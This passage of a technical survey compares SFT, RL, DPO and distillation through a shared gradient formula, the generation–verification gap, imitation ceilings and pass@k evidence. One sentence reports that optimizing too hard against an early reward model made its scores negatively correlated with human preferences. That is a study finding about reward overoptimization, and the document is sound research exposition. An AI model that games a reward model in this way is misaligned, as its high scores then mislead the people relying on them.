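The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ is the direction that makes the text more probable, and $\hat{A}$ is the advantage. The denominator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a probability that sets how much weight unlikely text receives. The mask is 0 or 1 and switches off updates that might destabilize training. In PPO and GRPO, for instance, it stops the update for a token whose probability has already moved too far from its value at sampling time. The table also includes DFT, which fits the formula with a denominator of 1. LUFFY adds another model's answers to RL.

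| Method | Source of the text | Denominator | Advantage | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations | Current policy | 1 | None |
| DFT | Demonstrations | 1 | 1 | None |
| REINFORCE | Own rollouts | Current policy | +1 or −1 | None |
| GRPO | Own rollouts | Policy that wrote the rollout | Normalized reward | Clipping |
| LUFFY, other model's answers | Another model | 1 | Normalized reward | None |

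For a correct answer, SFT and REINFORCE differ only in where the text comes from. If a model wrote an answer identical to a demonstration, both methods would make the same update. The formula therefore describes how a method changes the probability of a given text, but the results of the earlier experiments on forgetting and generalization often depended on which texts the model trained on.

Lv and colleagues conclude that SFT and RL optimize a single objective and don't conflict. This is true in that their objective contains both as separate terms. But someone still has to choose $\lambda$, and the two terms can favor different responses to the same prompt, for example when the model has found a correct solution that differs from the demonstration. Lv and colleagues then built a hybrid training method that switches between SFT and RL according to how well the model is doing.

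### A single algorithm for all stages

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, go further and run every stage of training with the same loss. Pretraining and SFT already maximize the likelihood of text. So does midtraining, a stage between the two that uses selected text such as mathematics and code. To bring in RL, the researchers use a method called MaxRL, which maximizes the logarithm of the model's success rate instead of the success rate itself. If $p_\theta(x)$ is the chance that the model answers prompt $x$ correctly, then

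$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\middle|\; y \text{ is correct}\right]$$

The right-hand side is the SFT gradient on the model's own correct answers. In practice, the model writes several answers to a prompt. Each correct answer gets a weight of 1 divided by the fraction of answers that are correct, and each wrong answer gets a weight of 0. For example, if one of four answers is correct, its weight is 4, and if all four are correct, each has a weight of 1.

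MaxRL thus makes RL more like SFT by adding a division by probability. DFT removes almost the same division from SFT to try to improve it, which makes it more like ordinary RL. MaxRL divides by the total probability of all correct answers, while SFT divides by the probability of one particular text. In the three-answer example, the MaxRL and SFT steps are identical when only answer 2 is correct. When answer 3 is also correct, MaxRL moves the logits by −0.6, +0.45 and +0.15, raising both correct answers, while SFT on answer 2 still lowers answer 3.

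Ordinary RL, GRPO and MaxRL therefore differ in how much they emphasize hard prompts. Compared with the plain policy gradient, GRPO divides the expected step by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and MaxRL divides it by $p$. At a success rate of $p = 0.3$, this makes the step about 2.2 times as large for GRPO and 3.3 times as large for MaxRL. At $p = 0.001$, the factors are about 32 and 1,000. No weighting helps when every sampled answer to a prompt is wrong, which can happen with a limited number of rollouts.

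Once every stage uses the same loss, developers can mix text from different stages and change the proportions over time. Song and colleagues tested this by training a 124-million-parameter model from scratch, using 20 billion tokens of ordinary text, 510 million tokens of solved logic puzzles, and RL on harder puzzles. The usual sequence kept them separate. In the mixed runs, the solved puzzles appeared during the last part of pretraining and again during RL. Models from the best mixed runs solved more puzzles in the end, including larger ones than any in training, and had lost almost none of their general ability before RL. With intermediate amounts of computation, the usual sequence produced more accurate models.

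In a second experiment, researchers trained a 760-million-parameter model with RL on mathematics problems, taking up to 5% of the tokens from earlier training text. Mathematics accuracy stayed about the same with this text mixed in, and the model's predictions on held-out text of the same kind improved, whereas they got worse in the usual sequence. But programming accuracy fell as the share of earlier text rose. When the researchers then trained all the resulting models with RL on programming, the one that had seen the most earlier text performed best. A KL penalty strong enough to limit the losses in the usual sequence also substantially reduced mathematics accuracy.

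These models are tiny by current standards, and no single mixture or schedule was best on every measure. With 2% of earlier text, a plain policy gradient gave higher accuracy on the first attempt, while MaxRL solved more problems at least once in several attempts. The researchers describe their framework as turning training into a question of which data to use, in what proportions and when. The shared formula doesn't determine any of these, or whether a person, a stronger model or the model itself should write the text, although every update depends on who writes it.

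### SFT as inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse RL infers from demonstrations a reward function that would explain them. Training raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the policy's own answers, while also updating the policy to increase its reward. This continues until the policy's answers and the demonstrations can no longer be told apart by their rewards.

SFT is a special case in which the policy serves as its own reward model, with the log-probability of an answer as its reward. Raising the reward of the demonstrations is then ordinary SFT. Lowering the reward of the model's own answers has no effect on average, because probabilities sum to one. In the three-answer example, raising the log-probability of answers 1, 2 and 3 changes the first logit by +0.4, −0.6 and −0.6. Multiplying each change by the probability of its answer gives +0.24, −0.18 and −0.06,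 which add up to zero.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that a variant of SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own answers, has the same expected updates as SFT. Generating the extra answers therefore brings no benefit. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* instead proposes learning a separate reward model from the demonstrations. On the face of it, this should not help, because the reward model learns from the same data that SFT would use.

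### Why use a reward model at all?

The same puzzle arises in RLHF, where the policy learns from a reward model's scores. Developers could instead train the policy directly on people's preferences, as direct preference optimization (DPO) does. The reward model can't contain more information about those preferences than the data it learned from, and sampling new answers from the policy adds no information about what people think of them.

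Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, two methods of training on human preferences produce the same policy. Both assume that the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The direct method uses the policy's log-probability as $r$ and adjusts the policy to fit the preferences. The two-stage method fits a separate reward model, then runs RL with a bonus for varied answers.

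The proof uses the fact that RL with such a bonus produces a policy whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{r}$. Suppose that the reward models and the policies are equally expressive, so that every reward function is the log-probability of some policy. The best-fitting reward is then $r = \log \hat{\pi}$, where $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy that the direct route would have found. RL on this reward produces $\hat{\pi}$ again, because $e^{\log \hat{\pi}} = \hat{\pi}$. A similar theorem covers training with a KL penalty. Both theorems assume that training finds the exact optimum.

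In practice, the longer route did better. The researchers trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarize online posts. They used the same preference data, starting model and DPO loss for both routes, so their stand-in for RL was "online" DPO. In this method, the policy writes 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the best and worst. The table, based on a later version of the paper, shows the percentage of the time GPT-4o preferred a model's summary to one written by a person.

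| Model size | SFT | DPO | DPO, two passes | Online DPO after SFT | Online DPO after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 26.2 | 49.7 | 52.2 | 56.1 | 59.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 30.5 | 54.9 | – | 60.8 | 59.4 |

For the smaller model, ranking its own summaries improved on ordinary DPO by almost 10 points without any new human judgments, while a second pass over the original data improved on it by only 2.5 points.

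Swamy and colleagues considered five existing explanations and found each of them incomplete:

- The model's own samples might be valuable in themselves. The researchers object that a reward model trained on the old data labels these samples, so they contain no new information about preferences.
- RL might keep the policy closer to its starting point. But both routes used the same regularization, and in other studies adding a KL penalty to DPO did not close the gap.
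- RL might have an easier optimization problem. Both routes used the same loss, however, and nearly tripling the number of posts for online DPO barely improved the result.
- Reward models might benefit from more varied data. Online DPO still improved on DPO when all the training summaries came from a single model.
- Reward models might generalize better to unfamiliar answers. They did, but they were also better at predicting preferences on data like their training set, and this explanation doesn't say why.

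The argument against the value of the model's own samples is the weakest of these. It is about the information a perfect learner could extract from the data, but real training takes a limited number of imperfect steps. Training on a model's own sample can help by targeting habits the model currently has, even if the label comes from old data. The forgetting experiments found large benefits from using the model's own samples, although they measured a different outcome.

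### The generation–verification gap

The researchers' explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In their maze example, checking a route only requires seeing whether it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while finding a route from anywhere in the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every point. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so a limited set of preferences may be enough to train a model to judge summaries well but too small to train one directly to write them well. RL then searches for a policy whose summaries the judging model scores highly, which rules out the many policies that fit the preferences but don't correspond to any simple reward.

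This doesn't contradict the theorem. Every reward corresponds to a policy and every policy to a reward, but computing the policy from the reward takes a full RL run. The policy is harder to learn because its logits have to reflect how each word affects the rest of the text, while the reward only has to score the finished text. DPO fits the policy directly to preferences, so it has to learn this harder function from the start.

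The experiments support the claim that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters picked the best of a 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did. Making the reward model larger than the summarizing model brought no clear benefit either.

Swamy and colleagues then tested tasks without the gap, where online DPO should lose its advantage if their explanation is right. They first asked for two-word summaries. Writing one takes hardly any planning, so it should be about as easy as judging one. Online DPO raised the smaller model's win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, a much smaller gain than before.

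In the other test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary hidden from the model. To score summaries this way, a reward model would need the reference, and a model that had the reference could copy it. Online DPO scored 0.352 and DPO 0.354. A second pass of ordinary DPO reached 0.358, so some improvement was still possible.

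Both results fit the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. A two-word summary leaves little room for the model's text to differ from the training data, which would also make training on its own samples matter less. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model isn't given the reference, so it probably ranks summaries poorly, and no method gains much from a poor ranking. The original explanation also implies that the advantage should disappear with enough preference data, but the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points in tests on different fractions of the dataset. The researchers suggest that learning to write summaries directly would take far more data than they had.

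These experiments compare two ways of learning from preferences, so they apply to SFT on demonstrations only by analogy. The case for a gap is stronger in RL with verifiable rewards, where a program can check a proof or run unit tests that the model would struggle to pass. The argument about information also changes, because a learned reward model adds no information beyond its training data, while each run of a unit test shows whether a new answer works, which the demonstrations may not show.

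## Can a model outperform the people or models it imitates?

A model trained by imitation can sometimes outperform its demonstrators, even without a reward. Many researchers conclude that it can't, because SFT on code learns only from programs that somebody has already written, whereas RL can use unit tests to reward a program that appears in no demonstration. Their conclusion is provably true under certain assumptions, but those assumptions often fail in practice.

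### The argument for a ceiling

SFT reaches its lowest possible loss when the model's distribution matches the demonstrators' distribution. Such a model also makes the demonstrators' mistakes, and as often as they do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this observation into a short proof. Suppose that $k$ demonstrators answer the same questions equally often, and that demonstrator $i$ earns an average reward of $R_i$. A perfect imitator behaves as if it picked a demonstrator at random for each question and answered as that person would, so its average reward is

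$$R_{\text{imitator}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \;\le\; \max_i R_i$$

If one demonstrator is right 50% of the time and another 70%, the imitator is right 60% of the time. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any distribution, so more demonstrations or a larger model would not help.

RL has a different optimum from imitation. In the three-answer example, if the demonstrators gave the right answer 30% of the time, an imitator would also be right 30% of the time, while RL would keep raising that share toward 100%. RL could also reinforce a right answer that no demonstrator gave, as long as the model sometimes produced it.

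### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

OpenAI's early work on RLHF is the best-known evidence for the argument. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The demonstrations were short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. For RLHF, the researchers collected people's comparisons of summaries and used PPO with a KL penalty. Hired labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time, and those of an SFT model ten times as large 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries were still preferred about 65% of the time after the researchers corrected for their greater length.

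Labelers also rated the summaries on a seven-point scale, giving the top score to 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries, 23% of the human-written ones and 20% of those by an SFT model of the same size. SFT produced summaries about as good as the ones it imitated, as the ceiling argument predicts. But the ceiling was low because the demonstrations were casual notes. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the researchers could not also afford an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. The study therefore doesn't show how RLHF would have compared with SFT if the SFT model had been trained on summaries by careful writers.

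The same paper contains a counterexample, in which labelers rated news summaries by T5, a model trained only by supervised learning, above the reference summaries it had learned from. Those references were easy to beat, since labelers also preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, says that performance after SFT is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators." By the proof above, a faithful imitator would fall short of that cap, because it also reproduces the work of less skilled annotators. The Llama 2 team credits RLHF for models that write better than annotators, because people can judge writing they could not have produced (the generation–verification gap). The report has no experiment that isolates this effect. The team did compare 180 answers written by annotators with the SFT model's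 own and found the model's often just as good, so they moved their annotation budget from demonstrations to preferences.

These models are far behind current ones, but the view persists. *mR3* (2025), a paper on training models to grade answers, explains the effect of a weaker teacher this way: a teacher's outputs "somewhat define the upper bound" for the student.

### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the broadest case that imitation limits what a model can achieve. They argue that imitating people "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important areas, because human data can't contain theorems and scientific results that nobody has found yet. For example, a model trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would explain physics in Newton's terms. To get beyond Newton's physics, it would have to make predictions and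 test them against the world.

Silver and Sutton apply the same argument to RLHF. When people score an answer without seeing the results of acting on it, the model can't learn strategies that the raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton therefore favor rewards measured in the world, such as a student's exam results or the strength of a new material. A learned reward model adds another limit. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized too hard against an early reward model, its scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

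Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs a program can check. It started with about 100,000 human proofs, generated 100 million more through RL, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The essay reports no new experiments, and AlphaProof began with human examples. In 2026, AI systems proved several long-open mathematical conjectures. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) covers one of them, the local smoothing conjecture of 1991. Such proofs show that whole systems can exceed the people they learned from, but they don't show which stage of training is responsible.

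### Averaging out mistakes

The proof of a ceiling assumes that the model samples from its learned distribution unchanged. But developers often lower the temperature, a number by which the program divides the logits before applying the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the most probable token receives nearly all the probability.

Suppose that each question has five possible answers. Every demonstrator is right 60% of the time on every question, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong answers. A perfect imitator then gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and each wrong one 0.1. Lowering the temperature has the following effect:

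| Temperature | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% |
| Near 0 | 100% |

Choosing the most probable answer works like a vote among the demonstrators. The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. Zhang and colleagues proved that this also works with a single demonstrator who makes mistakes at random.

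Voting doesn't help when demonstrators make the same mistakes. Suppose they all know the answers to 60% of the questions and share one misconception about each of the rest. Every demonstrator is still right 60% of the time, and so is the model at any temperature. Voting can even lower accuracy. If 40% of demonstrators answer a question correctly and the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, faithful sampling is right 40% of the time, and choosing the most probable answer is never right.

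Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the favorable case with facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each knew a random share of the facts and believed random falsehoods about the rest, then trained GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable token. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

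### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on human data by training three 50-million-parameter models from scratch on chess games from the website Lichess, using the same next-token loss as SFT. The first model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second on players up to 1300 and the third on players up to 1500. The training data gave each game as a string of written moves, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five tries, it lost the game.

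At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500, well above the best players in their training data. At a temperature of 1, they did not play better than those players. The third model did not outperform the best players in its training data at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by over 5 points in some positions. This fits the voting explanation, because a weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder that few others would have made.

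The researchers attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its training games. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves in those games varied less than those in the other two datasets. Most such positions come from the opening, though, so the measurement is weak evidence about diversity in the middle of the game, where many blunders happen. A simpler possibility is that such a small network can't play much above 1500 without being given the board position, since both successful models ended up near that rating.

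Maia, an earlier chess model, shows both the benefit and the limit of the voting effect. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, describes nine networks trained to predict the moves of players at different levels. Each plays better than the players it learned from, and the developers compare it to a committee whose members' individual mistakes average out. But when a person makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. Voting can't remove these blunders because many players evidently make the same ones.

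Zhang and colleagues interpret their result cautiously. Their models made fewer mistakes than the players they imitated, but the experiment gives no evidence that the models found ideas a strong human player would have missed.

### Imitating only the best answers

Developers can also choose which answers the model imitates. In rejection sampling, a checker selects from the model's own answers, and the model trains on the selected ones, which are better on average than what it produces without the checker. Developers can repeat the process after each round of training.

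*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) applied this to chains of thought. The model writes out its reasoning for many questions, and a program keeps the reasoning that leads to the right answer. When the model gets a question wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to that answer. Each round ends with SFT on both sets. The hints let the model learn from questions it never solves unaided, for which filtering alone would leave no training data.

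STaR needs a starting model that does better than chance, and GPT-2 was too weak for it even in arithmetic. STaR's filter also checks only the answer, so on yes-or-no questions, where about half of all guesses are right, a lot of bad reasoning gets through. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether its answer is right.

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) tested ReST-EM, a version without hints, on Google's PaLM 2 models. After a few rounds on competition mathematics and programming problems, the models did significantly better than those trained only on human solutions. The method still needs problems and a way to score answers, and the researchers warn that it can overfit. In *Self-training Language Models for Arithmetic Reasoning*, Kadlčík and Štefánik report a similar benefit on six arithmetic datasets. One round of self-training gave correct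 results in 13.9% more cases, and training continuously on newly written answers gave correct results in 25.9% more.

When no program can check a model's answers, people or a reward model can select which ones to train on. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) had a model revise its summaries in response to written human comments, then trained it on the best revisions. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% when the model had trained on its first drafts. Each figure has a margin of error of 5 points, so the model roughly matched people but did not clearly outperform them.

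Llama 2 also relied on selection. Until the fourth version of its RLHF models, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which a reward model picks the best samples and the model is fine-tuned on them. The early progress that the team credits to RLHF therefore came from SFT updates. The third version was trained only on samples from the second and got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data largely solved the problem.

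Whether this still counts as imitation is partly a matter of definition, because training uses the SFT loss but the filter acts as a reward of 1 or 0. These results show that the limit on the model's performance depends on the quality of the selected text, not on the loss. But filtering can only select from what the model writes, so, like RL, it has difficulty with answers that the model never produces.

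### Combining what different demonstrators know

The proof of a ceiling also assumes that all the demonstrators answer the same mix of questions, but people tend to write about what they know. If a doctor and a lawyer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, each scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of medical and legal questions. If each wrote 80% of the demonstrations in their own field and 20% of those in the other, a perfect imitator would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, beating both at a temperature of 1 without any vote or reward.

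Abreu and colleagues proved that with two demonstrators, $a$ and $b$, a faithful imitator can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\right] > 0$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are their average rewards on question $x$, and $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the shares of that question's demonstrations that each wrote. In other words, the better demonstrator on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it. In the example, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in both fields. If the doctor and the lawyer wrote equally often about everything, the product would be zero.

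In a second experiment with fictional facts, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. GPT-2 still answered almost every question correctly when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Unlike a plain vote, this works even when everyone outside a field shares the same misconception, as long as they rarely write about that field.

A harder test is to ask the model questions that no demonstrator could answer. One expert might know who founded a company, and another might know where that person was born, but neither knows where the company's founder was born. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples that combined two facts known to the same expert. On questions that needed facts from two different experts, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing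 strategies. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate step first, because this chain of thought split each question into two that individual experts could answer.

The simulated experts in this last test never wrote anything false, so the test was easier than learning from real text. The researchers also say their account doesn't cover the discovery of skills that no demonstrator has.

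### Students and their teachers

A distilled student often performs much worse than its teacher, so the ceiling set by the teacher's ability has little practical effect. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained copies of one student on different teachers' answers to the same prompts. The students scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on CL-bench, which tests how well a model uses information in its prompt. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 but produced the weakest student, while a mid-ranked teacher produced the best. Kimi-K3's student learned to reason at similar length to its teacher but was less accurate.

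*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) found the same pattern in agents that work through a command line. The researchers collected 8,100 successful runs from each teacher on a common set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at solving the tasks, but SFT on its runs produced the weakest students. Since every run had succeeded, the difference must come from how the teachers worked and how much of that the students could learn.

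Some student models outperform their teachers, usually by a small margin. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) studied on-policy distillation with a teacher built from the student's own network. For three of four models, the student scored higher than its teacher in both mathematics and programming. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, averaged 36.2 in mathematics, compared with 35.3 for its teacher.

*SWE-growth* (2026) reports a larger gain with a teacher that was no better than its student. The student, a programming agent, initially solved 195 of 688 software tasks, and its teacher solved 192. The researchers trained the student on tasks where the teacher had a verified advantage, first with SFT and then with GRPO. Afterwards it solved 208, including 25 that neither model had solved before. A few of the 25 may be due to luck, since an agent that solves a task on one run can fail it on the next.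 Because GRPO is a form of RL, the result also doesn't show how much the student would have gained from imitation alone.

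## Does reinforcement learning add abilities the model did not have?

RL trains a model only on answers the model wrote itself, which may limit what RL can teach. If RL only raises the probability of answers the base model could already give, the trained model can never solve a problem that the base model wouldn't solve with enough attempts. Only SFT could then add new abilities, although people who argue that imitation has a limit usually see RL as the way past it.

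### What pass@k measures

Most of the evidence uses pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

| Chance per attempt | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 22.6% |
| 2% | 27.6% | 99.4% |
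| 60% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose RL raises the chance of solving a problem from 2% to 60%. The model becomes far more useful to someone who asks once, but its pass@256 hardly changes. If the chance started at 0.01% instead, pass@256 would rise from 2.5% to 100%. Researchers therefore take a rise in pass@k at large $k$ as a sign that RL added something, and a rise in pass@1 alone as a sign that RL made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Because a language model gives every possible text some probability, an answer the base model "could already give" means, in practice, one that turns up within a few hundred or a few thousand attempts.

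### Base models overtake their RL-trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards. For mathematics they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also tested models for programming and for mathematics with images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew, usually to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

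The researchers also ran GRPO themselves, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows results in percent.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

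Most of the pass@1 gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, and pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4. Some of the narrowing may come from training too long on a small set of problems. The table also suggests that the model was still far below any ceiling. After 450 steps, it solved 28% of new problems in one attempt, while the base model could solve 69% when given 256 attempts.

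The RL-trained models also solved almost no problems that the original models had missed. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the RL-trained one solved 20, including one that the original had missed.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the RL-trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model, because the base model gave the RL-trained model's answers low perplexity, meaning high probability. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two problems and because perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer. If a model gives each of 500 tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If one of those tokens has a probability of 0.0001 instead, the perplexity is still only 1.13, although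 the model would almost never write that token. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes RL's gain on hard competition problems to a few decisions of this kind, which the base model would not make.

Later work has repeated the main finding, though sometimes with little data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The drop in pass@64 would be a single problem on a 30-problem test such as the AIME. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always choosing the most probable token, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when it was sampled 64 times on each. It was right in 23.5% of single attempts, so RL had corrected mistakes that the model did not make every time.

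### Distillation adds solutions

Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern for a distilled model. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT on reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and the resulting model beat the base model at every $k$ tested. They conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while current RL methods do not. However, R1 had itself been through extensive RL, so the comparison doesn't show how R1 acquired the reasoning that the smaller model learned from it.

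In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers to each competition problem from published models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and grouped answers with similar wording. RL reduced the number of distinct answers, both wrong and right. SFT increased the number of distinct right answers but did not remove the wrong ones.

The drop in distinct wrong answers is unsurprising, because a model that is right more often has fewer wrong answers to group. The drop in distinct right answers is more informative, because it happened even though the RL-trained models gave more right answers in total. The researchers also sorted sentences into types and counted each type. RL made the frequencies fall about 2.5 times as steeply from the most common type to the rarest, so the models relied on fewer kinds of steps. SFT made them fall about a third as steeply.

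The SFT models in the main comparison were all distilled from R1, so the expansion probably comes from the teacher's text rather than from the SFT loss. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, its pass@256 fell.

### Lucky guesses

Pass@k can also rise because a model guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example in which the base model reached a pass@k of 100% after 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers.

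One proposed measure is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of this share over all values of $\tau$, with weight $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$. For pass@256, 92% of the weight falls on values of $\tau$ below 1%, so a model can score well by solving problems only rarely. On five kinds of mathematics problems that differed from the training data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts and 1.1% in at least four fifths. After RL with GRPO, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. These gains don't show that RL added abilities, because raising the success rate on a problem from 2% to 60% would also improve this measure, and both sides of the debate accept that RL makes a model more reliable.

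In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a correct answer only if another language model judged its chain of thought correct too. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO beat its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had tested a DAPO-trained model of the same size on final answers alone and found that its base model overtook it as $k$ increased. The stricter measure counts incomplete reasoning as wrong, so part of the RL-trained model's lead may come from writing out steps that the base model skips.

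Guessing can't explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where unit tests are nearly impossible to pass by luck. They also read the base model's correct answers to AIME problems that it solved in under 5% of attempts. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one of these answers had sound reasoning.

### Longer training

Another reply is that most RL runs are too short to discover anything. The best-known example is ProRL (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model with RL for much longer than usual. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites it as evidence that prolonged RL can solve problems the base model fails even with extensive sampling. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier runs had covered a single subject and stopped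 too soon, but acknowledged some loss of pass@k. Matsutani and colleagues point out that ProRL started from a model distilled from R1. That model may therefore have given RL more to build on than the base models in most of the other comparisons.

### Experiments with known pretraining data

To show that RL added an ability, an experiment has to rule out two other explanations, that the base model could already solve the problem but rarely did, and that it got the right answer by luck. The strongest evidence would come from a model whose pretraining data the researchers chose. Before RL, the model should fail at a type of problem over hundreds or thousands of attempts. After RL, it should solve new problems of that type within a few attempts, using steps that a program can check.

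Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) come close to this standard in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and counted a solution only if every step was right. On new problems of the same length, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. They then trained the models with RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved in 128 attempts. This raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed.

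The researchers argue that this reconciles the two sides. Standard mathematics and programming tests cover material that is common in pretraining data, so RL has little to add at large $k$. It adds most when the training problems are just beyond what the model can do reliably. The model also needs some exposure to the subject during pretraining. RL failed on word problems with a new setting if that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but worked if simple examples of it made up 1%.

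Abdulsalam and colleagues meet the standard most fully. They pretrained a small model on a puzzle in which fixed rules replace groups of letters with single letters. They then used RL to teach it to reduce a long string to one letter, rewarding it based on the final letter and the output format. At the harder levels, a solution that applied one rule at a time didn't fit within the 256-token limit on answers. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, but after RL it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

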